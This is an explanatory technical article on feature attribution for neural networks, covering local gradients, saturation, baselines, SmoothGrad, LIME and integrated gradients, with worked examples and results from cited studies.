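# Feature attribution beyond the local gradient: integrated gradients, baselines and feature selection

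## What attribution asks and what a gradient measures

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the model's input a score. Here a model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns an output. The features might be pixel brightness values, the numbers that stand for words in a sentence, or the columns of a table about loan applicants. The output might be the probability that a scan shows a disease. An attribution is a second list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution to that output. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a large positive score means that the feature raised the output strongly, a large negative score means that it lowered the output, and a score near zero means that it had little influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly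 and Yan, 2017) mentions a doctor who wants to see which part of an image led to a diagnosis and a developer who wants to find out why a model errs.

Attribution explains a model's output for one input, whereas statisticians have long used feature selection to find the features that are useful across a whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, show the difference with a classifier that separates points inside a triangle from points outside it. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but the classification of a point near one of the two shorter edges depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

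Attribution is difficult because the word "contributed" has more than one reasonable meaning. None of the difficulty comes from missing information about the function, since anyone who holds the model can compute its output for any input. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) points out that the cause of an output is far from obvious in a complex system, even a fully known and deterministic one.

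### From coefficients to gradients

In a linear model, a feature's gradient and its attribution are closely related. Such a model has the form f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, where b is the intercept and each coefficient w is the amount by which the output rises when its feature rises by one unit. To explain an output, analysts usually multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. The products add up to the output minus the intercept.

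The coefficient and the product can still rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The coefficients rank the second investment higher, because an extra dollar there returns about ten times as much. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products rank the first higher, because it accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000, a slip, since its own total is $115,000). Both rankings are correct, since the coefficients measure the return on the next dollar and the products measure how much each investment contributes to the total.

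A deep network has no single coefficient per feature. The image classifier in the Google blog post has 22 layers, and the weights of its first layer alone do not cover what the network computes. The usual substitute is the gradient: the list of derivatives ∂f/∂x1, …, ∂f/∂xn, each of which measures the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. For a linear model the gradient is exactly the list of coefficients, wherever one takes it. For a nonlinear model it varies from input to input, and the local gradient is its value at the input under study. If each feature i changes by a small amount d_i, then

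f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + d1·∂f/∂x1 + … + dn·∂f/∂xn.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, in which a linear model replaces the real one close to x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated their image explanations this way. They began with a linear classifier, where the size of a weight gives the importance of a pixel, and then used the gradient in place of the weights. The pixels with the largest absolute derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the class score most. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, gives all the derivatives in one backward pass, so the method needs very little computation.

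Baehrens and colleagues also keep the sign of the derivative. In a two-class classifier, a positive derivative means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the positive class. The gradient points in the direction in which that probability rises fastest. They note that the explanation is a zero vector where the probability is flat.

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives gradient × input, the counterpart of coefficient times value in a linear model. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but for any other model it extends the local slope all the way to zero, even though the slope may change along the way.

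All of these calculations also require a choice between explaining a classifier's logits and explaining its probabilities. The classifier first computes a logit, or raw score, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k, where S_c is the logit of class c. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a feature that raises all the logits equally raises the logit for "cat" without changing the probability of "cat".

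A probability also cannot exceed 1, and this limit can shrink a feature's measured contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of an output σ(x1 + x2), where σ is the sigmoid, the two-class relative of softmax, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They measure contributions from an input of zeros, where the output is 0.5. With x1 = 100 and x2 = 0, the first feature gets a contribution of 0.5. With both features at 100, it gets only 0.25, although its value has not changed. Its contribution to the sum inside the sigmoid is 100 in both cases, so they recommend explaining the value before this final step. Sundararajan and colleagues define the model's output as a number between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit.

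### Two features that can stand in for each other

A function of two features is enough to pull these quantities apart:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), at the input (1, 1).

The output equals the sum of the features, s, until s reaches 1, and then stays at 1. A neural network can compute this with a single hidden unit, because min(1, s) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − s), and max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of such networks. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network that behaves this way to illustrate saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes to the input barely affect it.

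At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the point where the output stops rising. Raising or lowering either feature slightly leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are zero. Gradient × input multiplies these derivatives by 1, so it is also zero for both features.

The obvious next step is to try a larger change. Ablation means removing a feature, usually by replacing its value, and recording how far the output moves. On images, researchers have done this by sliding a grey patch across the picture and watching the probability of the correct class. With zero as the replacement value, the function gives:

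| Input (x1, x2) | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Setting either feature alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The gradient and single ablation therefore both give each feature a score of zero, even though the two features together are responsible for the entire output.

Saturation alone hides a feature from the gradient but not from ablation. The Google blog post uses the function min(x, 5) at x = 8. The derivative there is also zero, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, so ablation detects the feature. In the two-feature case, the features are also redundant. Each can substitute for the other, so removing one at a time reveals neither.

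Single ablation and the gradient give too much total credit to features that need each other, and too little to features that can replace each other. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at (1, 1). The output is 1, and removing either feature reduces it to 0, so single ablation credits each feature with 1, for a total of 2, twice the output. The gradient gives the same credits because both derivatives are 1. Neither error can occur in a linear model. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input, single ablation and the more elaborate methods compared by Ancona and colleagues all credit each feature of a linear model with its coefficient times its value. Ancona and colleagues prove that no method in their comparison can match the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly.

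Ablation has another weakness: it can create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything the model saw in training. If x1 and x2 were always equal in the training data, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are such inputs, and the middle rows of the table describe the model in a region where no data constrained its behaviour. This hardly matters for a formula on paper, but it can matter for an image classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop after someone alters pixels simply because the network never saw such a picture.

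Replacing a value with zero also assumes that zero means "absent". Researchers call the input that represents absence the baseline, or the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline, arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with a case in which the cause was missing. For object recognition they propose a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by deciding what one wants to measure differences against. The choice can determine whether there is any change to attribute. For example, the output of min(1, x1 + x2) is 1 higher at (1, 1) than at (0, 0), but the same at (1, 1) as at (1, 0), so only the first baseline gives a change to divide between the inputs.

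A path from the baseline to the actual input is a continuous series of intermediate inputs. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises both features together. The output is 0.5 at (0.25, 0.25) and reaches its ceiling of 1 at (0.5, 0.5), halfway along the path. A different path could raise x1 from 0 to 1 first and then raise x2, in which case the output would reach 1 before x2 changed.

### Three questions about one prediction

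Someone who wants the output at (1, 1) explained may be asking any of three questions, each with a different answer.

The local gradient measures what a small change to each feature would do. At (1, 1), a small change to either feature would do nothing, so the local gradient is zero. Baehrens and colleagues start from the question of what a small change would do. One of their applications is drug discovery, where chemists have a compound and must decide how to modify it to improve its properties. The same question arises for someone who wants to make a classifier fail by changing an image as little as possible. Ancona and colleagues call the answers local attributions. We call this starting point the local-gradient view.

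*What accounts for the difference from a reference input?* Relative to (0, 0), the output differs by 1, and an attribution divides that difference between x1 and x2. Methods that do this include integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the reference back through the network layer by layer. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes both as reference-based. Both aim for attributions that sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and Shrikumar and colleagues, who introduced DeepLIFT, call it summation-to-delta. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided. Giving x1 and x2 half each satisfies it, and so does giving x1 everything, which is the result of raising x1 first. A method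 therefore needs a further rule to choose the division. Ancona and colleagues call these attributions global, which can mislead because they still explain a single prediction.

*Which features are enough for the prediction?* If x1 stays at 1 and x2 is set to zero, the output is still 1, so x1 alone is enough. By the same test, x2 alone is enough, but keeping neither feature is not. A set of features that preserves the prediction when all the others are removed is called a sufficient set. This function has two sufficient sets of size one and gives no reason to prefer either. For x1·x2, the only sufficient set contains both features. The answer is a list of features to keep, without amounts that could be summed.

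The feature-selection view consists of methods that start from sufficiency. Some train a second model, a selector, to choose which features to keep for each input. Others search one input directly for a small sufficient set. Anchors, a related method, produces a rule instead of a set, for instance that certain words must be present. In Sarpong and Commey's summary, the prediction must stay the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the rule holds and the rest of the input varies, where δ is a tolerance that the user sets. The user also chooses how the rest of the input varies. A set that is sufficient when zeros replace the other features may not be sufficient when random values replace them. For example, in min(1, x1 + x2), keeping x1 at 1 preserves the output if x2 becomes 0, but not if x2 can become −1.

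## What local gradients get right and where saturation makes them fail

The local gradient needs only one backward pass and no baseline, so it takes less computation and fewer decisions from the user than most other attributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts only the plain gradient as free of a baseline, since even gradient × input compares the input with zero.

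The gradient also depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x − ReLU(x − 1) describe two different small networks, but both equal x up to x = 1 and stay at 1 after that, so both have a slope of 1 below that point and 0 above it. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) call this property implementation invariance. They say it follows from the chain rule, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers to get the slope of the whole function. The finite differences that DeepLIFT uses do not generally obey the chain rule in a network with several units per layer, so DeepLIFT can give two equivalent networks different attributions. This matters in practice because training from different initial weights can produce different final weights for the same function.

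For very small changes to the input, the gradient gives the right answer by definition, because the error of the first-order approximation shrinks faster than the change itself. Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers are piecewise linear, so the approximation is exact until the input crosses into another piece. Gradients also provably succeed on tasks confined to a small enough neighbourhood of the input.

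### Where small changes are the question

Baehrens and colleagues tested the gradient on a problem where chemists already knew many of the relevant features. They trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds, each described by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. They computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones.

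Compounds that contain an epoxide, a ring of one oxygen and two carbon atoms, tend to cause mutations, but steroids are an exception. The gradients also reflected this. For the epoxide feature, they were just below zero for almost all steroids with an epoxide and positive for almost all other compounds with one. However, the feature is a count, so the smallest possible change is 1, and the derivative only approximates the effect of that change.

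Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image classifiers. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. To locate objects, they used the brightest pixels as seeds for a segmentation program, which extended them to neighbouring areas of similar colour, since the gradient might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was respectable for a network trained without object locations. The result is evidence that large gradients often fall on or near the object, but not that they measure how much each pixel contributed to the score.

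Weather forecasters have used adjoint models to compute the same quantity. An adjoint model carries the sensitivity of a forecast quantity, such as the wind speed in a region, back to the initial state of the atmosphere, as backpropagation does in a neural network. Higgs and colleagues report that Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients through GraphCast, a neural weather model, to correct its starting conditions, and that the corrections reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%.

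Higgs and colleagues also tested gradients against an independent reference. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could compute the true sensitivities without the network. They built similar references for gradient × input and for integrated gradients. With one exception, the sizes of each method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for its own type of question, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with references built for another type. A method can therefore look poor simply because it was compared with a reference for a different type of question.

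The network's gradients agreed least with the true sensitivities in the calm parts of the system, where its forecasts were most accurate. The gradients are exact for the network, so any mismatch comes from what the network learned. Small errors do not grow in a calm region, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong slopes.

### A feature with no slope

The simplest example of saturation has one variable. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) use

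f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2, with a baseline of 0.

At x = 2 the input to the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output of f is 1. The slope of a ReLU is 0 for any negative input, and backpropagation multiplies by that slope, so the derivative of f is also 0. At the baseline the output is 0. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise from 0 to 1, but its gradient-based attribution is 0.

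Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the gradient violates a condition they call sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. This condition concerns what explains a difference from a baseline. The zero gradient still correctly describes the effect of small changes, since the output doesn't change until x falls by more than 1.

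Smooth functions level off more gradually. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − exp(−5x). At x = 1, the output has risen by 0.993 from its value at 0, but the slope is only 0.034, so gradient × input would credit x with about 3% of the rise.

An output can also be flat because it has not yet started to rise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for language models, gives the example ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (0, 0). Both derivatives are zero there, and the output stays at zero until x1 + x2 exceeds 2. The smoother functions that many language models use instead of ReLU, such as GELU, have similar regions that are nearly flat.

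The gradient can be zero at a peak as well as on a plateau. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so the gradient is zero. The second derivatives still show that the horizontal coordinate matters, because the probability falls on both sides, but they give no reason to prefer one direction over the other. On a true plateau the second derivatives are also zero, and Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that using them then gives no meaningful explanation.

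### The softmax factor

Classifiers add a further source of flatness at their last step. Write p for the probability of the class under study, S for its logit, and R for the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Then

p = exp(S) / (exp(S) + R).

Differentiating with respect to S by the quotient rule gives

∂p/∂S = exp(S)·R / (exp(S) + R)² = p(1 − p),

because exp(S)/(exp(S) + R) is p and R/(exp(S) + R) is 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, its largest possible value. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. A network that is almost certain of its answer therefore has tiny probability gradients, even if the logit still responds strongly to the input.

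A feature usually affects the other logits too. Collecting all the terms gives

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) · (∂S/∂x_i − A_i),

where A_i is the average of the other logits' derivatives, weighted by the probabilities of their classes. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature of a given input. It shrinks all the gradients together and leaves their order unchanged, so it can explain why a saliency map is faint, but not why the brightest pixels lie in the wrong place. It does matter when someone compares gradients across inputs with different probabilities, or adds them up.

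Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the factor. Simonyan and colleagues had already chosen logits, partly because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. But saturation can start well before the softmax. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has no softmax, yet it is flat at x = 2 because its hidden ReLU unit outputs zero there. A deep network has many layers of such units, and a logit that depends on them can level off in the same way.

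### Measurements on trained networks

The main historical evidence that trained networks saturate comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's earlier paper on integrated gradients, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They tested the Inception image classifier on 30 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they multiplied all the pixel values by a number α and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). At each step they recorded the probability of the class that scored highest on the original.

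All 30 curves flattened as α rose, most of them by about α = 0.2, when the picture had a fifth of its full intensity. This happened even for photographs whose final probability was well below 1, so the upper limit on probabilities can't be the whole reason. The logits and the layers inside the network levelled off too. In the deepest layer plotted, which has 50,176 neurons, the pattern of activity beyond α = 0.6 was almost the same as for the full image, with a cosine distance below 0.01 (0 means the two patterns point in the same direction).

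In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the network labelled a photograph of a camera "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether those areas unexpectedly mattered to the network, the researchers blacked them out. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and they concluded that the gradient was a poor guide to which pixels mattered. They also report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images.

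The camera test is persuasive but not conclusive. Blacking out an area can fail to lower the score because the area is irrelevant, or because the rest of the picture is enough to keep the score high, as either feature alone can be in min(1, x1 + x2). The result is also consistent with the gradient being correct about small changes. At a probability of 0.9938, the softmax factor is about 0.006, so the bright areas of the map mark the pixels with the most effect on a probability that barely changes. When the same researchers computed gradients on darker copies of the photograph, the gradients were much larger and fell mainly on the camera.

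Their example from a language model is harder to blame on softmax. The network predicted each next word in a collection of newspaper text, and the researchers scaled the numbers that stood for the preceding words in the same way as the pixels. In 20 passages, all but one of the curves ended flat. After "the shareholders claimed more", the network gave the word "than" a probability of 0.5307:

| Word | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
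|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |

At that probability the softmax factor is 0.249, almost its maximum, so the tiny gradients must come from inside the network. The researchers favour the integrated gradients because "than" often follows "more" in English. This argument relies on what a reader would expect, and the network could in principle have used some other clue. The sizes of the scores are firmer evidence, because the integrated gradients add up to 0.5322, close to the prediction, while the gradients are too small to account for it.

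The amount of saturation varied with the network. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output was flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1, but the local gradient was still taken in that range.

Later measurements confirm the flat logits but complicate the explanation. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured where on the path from the baseline to the image a logit reached 90% of its total change in three ImageNet classifiers. On average, this happened 0.28 of the way along the path for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19, so more than half the path was nearly flat in each network. For a photograph of a harvester, however, the gradient of the logit stayed well above zero along the flat stretch.

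The curve can be flat while the gradient is large, because the curve shows only how the score changes when all the features change together. Its slope is the sum of each feature's derivative times that feature's difference from the baseline, and positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, the function x1 − x2 stays at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), although its derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere. "Saturation" in these experiments can therefore mean that the derivatives have vanished, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), or that large derivatives cancel along the path. In the camera photograph, the gradients of the probability were close to zero at high α, and the softmax factor probably accounts for part of the contrast with the harvester. Whether the derivatives vanish or cancel, the local gradient is not a reliable guide to which pixels raised the score.

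### Whether gradients flatten during training

The 2016 finding of saturation in well-trained networks was surprising because saturation was known to hinder training, which adjusts the weights by following gradients and stalls where they vanish. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that the gradients of important features are not saturated early in training, and saturate only after the network has learned those features well enough to place the input far from the decision boundary, the point at which the predicted class would change.

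For probabilities, part of this follows from the algebra above. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.99 for an image, the softmax factor shrinks about 25-fold. It is still an open question whether the logit also becomes less sensitive to the features the network has learned. One could test this by comparing the sizes of the logit gradients for the same inputs at successive stages of training.

No later work appears to have done exactly this. The nearest is *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), which follows the logit gradients of a small convolutional network as it learns to classify mathematical curves from a list of numbers, one for each prime. After the first pass through the training data, the gradients look like noise. By the fourth, they form a smooth pattern, and over training they concentrate on the smaller primes, where the two classes are easiest to separate. But each plotted map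 is divided by its own largest value, which removes the overall size of the gradients, and the hypothesis is about that size. The maps are also averages over many curves.

There is evidence that saturation occurs in newer networks, but it doesn't show when saturation develops. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined a connection inside GPT-2, an early transformer language model, while gradually replacing the connection's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the replacement. This result concerns the network's internal activity rather than its input features, but it shows that a transformer can have flat regions at both ends of a path.

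Gradients can fail on modern networks for reasons other than saturation. *LibraGrad* (2024) argues that they perform poorly on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, because some components unbalance the gradients as they pass backwards through the layers. Poor results for the plain gradient in a comparison are therefore weak evidence of saturation. On the image classifier ResNet50, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that methods with a baseline generally did better than methods without one. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer the output of language and vision-language models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. Saturation would explain both results, but neither experiment isolates it as the cause.

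### Averaging or fitting near the input

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with an average over many nearby points. It makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/n) · [∂f/∂x_i at x + ε1, plus …, plus ∂f/∂x_i at x + εn].

Each ε is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes abruptly wherever the input crosses from one linear piece to the next, so two images that look identical can have quite different saliency maps. The method averages out much of this variation. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of σ as a trade-off, because more noise makes the explanation more stable but less local.

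Saturation is a different problem. In the one-variable example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 0 above it, so SmoothGrad's score at x = 2 is the probability that the noise is less than −1. This probability is about 0.00003 for σ = 0.25, 0.023 for σ = 0.5 and 0.16 for σ = 1. A larger σ raises the score, but it also spreads the noisy copies far from the input. The score stays below 0.5 for any σ, because half of the copies land above 2, where the function is flat.

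Noise is even less likely to follow the path to black when the input is an image. An input to Inception has 150,528 numbers, and adding independent noise to each almost never darkens the whole picture uniformly. Noise may move the image out of a flat region in some other direction, but the method doesn't direct it towards the darker images where the score rose. Baehrens and colleagues found a similar limit in 2009, when they estimated class probabilities by averaging over nearby training points. Averaging over a wider area helped only for points not too far from the class boundary.

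LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, approximates a complex model around a single input with a simpler one. It generates altered copies of the input, records the complex model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, giving more weight to the copies closest to the input. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs only outputs, so it also works for models that have no useful gradients, such as decision trees. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the user has to fit a new model for every input, and that the choice of altered copies is somewhat arbitrary, which makes it more important to check that the fitted model reflects the original model.

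A linear fit can only reflect changes that occur among its samples. Around x = 2 in the one-variable example, samples between 1.5 and 2.5 all give an output of 1, so the fitted slope is zero. Samples spread evenly from 0 to 4 give a slope of about 0.16. For text and images, LIME usually makes larger changes, removing whole words or patches, which can take the input off the plateau.

For example, we can fit a linear model to min(1, x1 + x2) around (1, 1), using the four inputs in which each feature is either kept at 1 or set to 0. The output is 1 at all of them except (0, 0), where it is 0. If all four inputs have equal weight, each feature gets a coefficient of 0.5. If the weights fall so steeply with distance from (1, 1) that (0, 0) hardly counts, both coefficients drop towards zero.

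## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline to the input

SmoothGrad and LIME sample around the input in many directions, so they may never reach the region where the output rose. Integrated gradients samples along a single line, from a baseline in which the features are absent to the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) base attribution on a comparison with the absence of the cause, so crediting a feature requires following the gradient from the feature's absence to its presence.

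In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues offered a more practical reason, as speculation. A deep network spreads its computation over so many units that nobody can read it like a program, so they probed it with a series of altered inputs, hoping to trigger all of its internal workings. As the features grow from the baseline to their actual values, hidden units switch on one after another, and the gradients along the way reflect this.

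### The formula

For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight path from the baseline to the input. It is the baseline at α = 0, the input at α = 1, and a quarter of the way along at α = 0.25. If the baseline is a black image, the point at α = 0.25 is the input image at a quarter of its brightness. The derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the ordinary gradient for feature i, taken at a point on the path instead of at the input. The integral adds up these gradients along the path, and because α runs from 0 to 1, the total is also their average. The factor x_i − x′_i is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input.

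A feature's score is therefore its average slope along the path times its change from the baseline, in the same units as the output. Gradient × input has the same form when the baseline is zero, but it uses only the slope at the input. Sarpong and Commey note that the integrated-gradients formula is the Aumann–Shapley rule, a 1974 rule from economics that divides the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands.

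### Why the scores add up

Completeness, the property that the scores sum to the change in output, follows from two standard results in calculus. Let g(α) be the output at the point α on the path:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Then g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output at the input. When α rises slightly, every feature moves in proportion to its total change, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

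g′(α) = (x1 − x1′)·∂f/∂x1 + … + (xn − xn′)·∂f/∂xn,

with each derivative taken at the current point on the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side one term at a time gives the integrated gradients of the individual features, so

IG_1 + … + IG_n = f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated gradients gives every part of the path from the baseline to the input equal weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that if some parts get more weight than others, the attributions generally no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

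If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it is for a black image in most classifiers, the scores add up to roughly the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this most useful when people use the model's numerical output and not only the top label, for example to set insurance premiums.

Completeness also handles the saturated one-variable function from the previous section. If only one feature differs from the baseline, integrated gradients gives every other feature a score of zero, so the one that differs receives the entire change in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that completeness alone does not guarantee this for every attribution method, since another method could satisfy completeness while giving a nonzero score to a feature that never changed.

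The derivation has a gap for ReLU networks. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that the theorem for line integrals requires continuous derivatives, while the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. A path can cross a few kinks without difficulty, because isolated points do not affect an integral, but it can also run along a kink. For min(x1, x2), the slope jumps at every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on it. If a program takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, computing the function as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) gives all the credit to x1, while computing it as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) gives all the credit to x2, and the scores add up to 1 in both cases.

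### The two interchangeable features again

For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the local gradient and single ablation both gave each feature a score of zero. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the point at α on the path is (α, α), and the output there is min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to each feature is 1 until the output reaches 1 at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 over the path. Each feature increases by 1 from the baseline to the input, so each receives a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, which equals the increase in the output.

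The integral was easy here because the function has a formula with one kink. For a real network, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

1. Choose a baseline.
2. Create m inputs at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 on the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the gradient at each of them.
4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's difference from the baseline.
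6. Check that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and increase m if they do not.

The procedure needs nothing from the network except its outputs and gradients, and a program can process many of the points in one batch. With m = 5, the two-feature function gives:

| α | Input | Output | Gradient for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1 |
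| 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 2/5, so each feature receives 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the scores add up to 0.8, which is 20% too low. Taking the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end would replace α = 1 with α = 0 and give each feature 0.6, which is 20% too high. With four steps, α = 0.5 falls on the kink. If the program takes the slope there to be zero, only one of the four gradients is non-zero and each feature gets 0.25, which is a larger error than with five steps.

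More steps reduce the error. For this function and an odd number of steps m, the sum falls short by a fraction 1/m, so 21 steps are enough to get the error under 5%.

### How many steps a network needs

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because its output was highly nonlinear.

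Later step counts vary even more widely. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) chose 128 steps for the image classifier AlexNet after comparing the scores with those from 300 steps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which attributes predictions to visual concepts inside a network, found that 20 steps gave almost the same ranking as 300. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) examines a weather model for which four steps accounted for 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature. The baseline was the average climate, which is probably much closer to a real weather state than a black image is to a photograph.

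Language models have needed more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the sums for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged at about 500 steps, and the researchers used 1,000 for a Qwen model. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

Most of these counts rely on the sum as a check, and the sum can be right when the individual scores are wrong. An example is

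f(x1, x2) = x2 + x1·(x1 − x2), from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

At the point (α, α), the derivative is α for x1 and 1 − α for x2. Each averages 0.5 over the path, so the correct scores are 0.5 and 0.5. Five steps give 0.6 and 0.4. The two errors cancel, so the scores still add up to exactly 1. The same is true for any number of steps, even a single step, which gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. In a network built from ReLUs and linear layers, the gradient is constant between kinks, so they located every kink on the path, took one gradient in each interval, and obtained the integral exactly. They then compared the exact scores with approximate ones on three classifiers of small photographs, choosing the number of steps by the sum check:

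| Network | Average error after the sum check | Gradients for 5% error, evenly spaced | Gradients for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for the exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The counts for 5% error leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. By these counts, a few hundred steps were usually enough on these networks, but users relying on the sum check would often have stopped too early. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed less computation on average but did worse than the simpler sums on some images.

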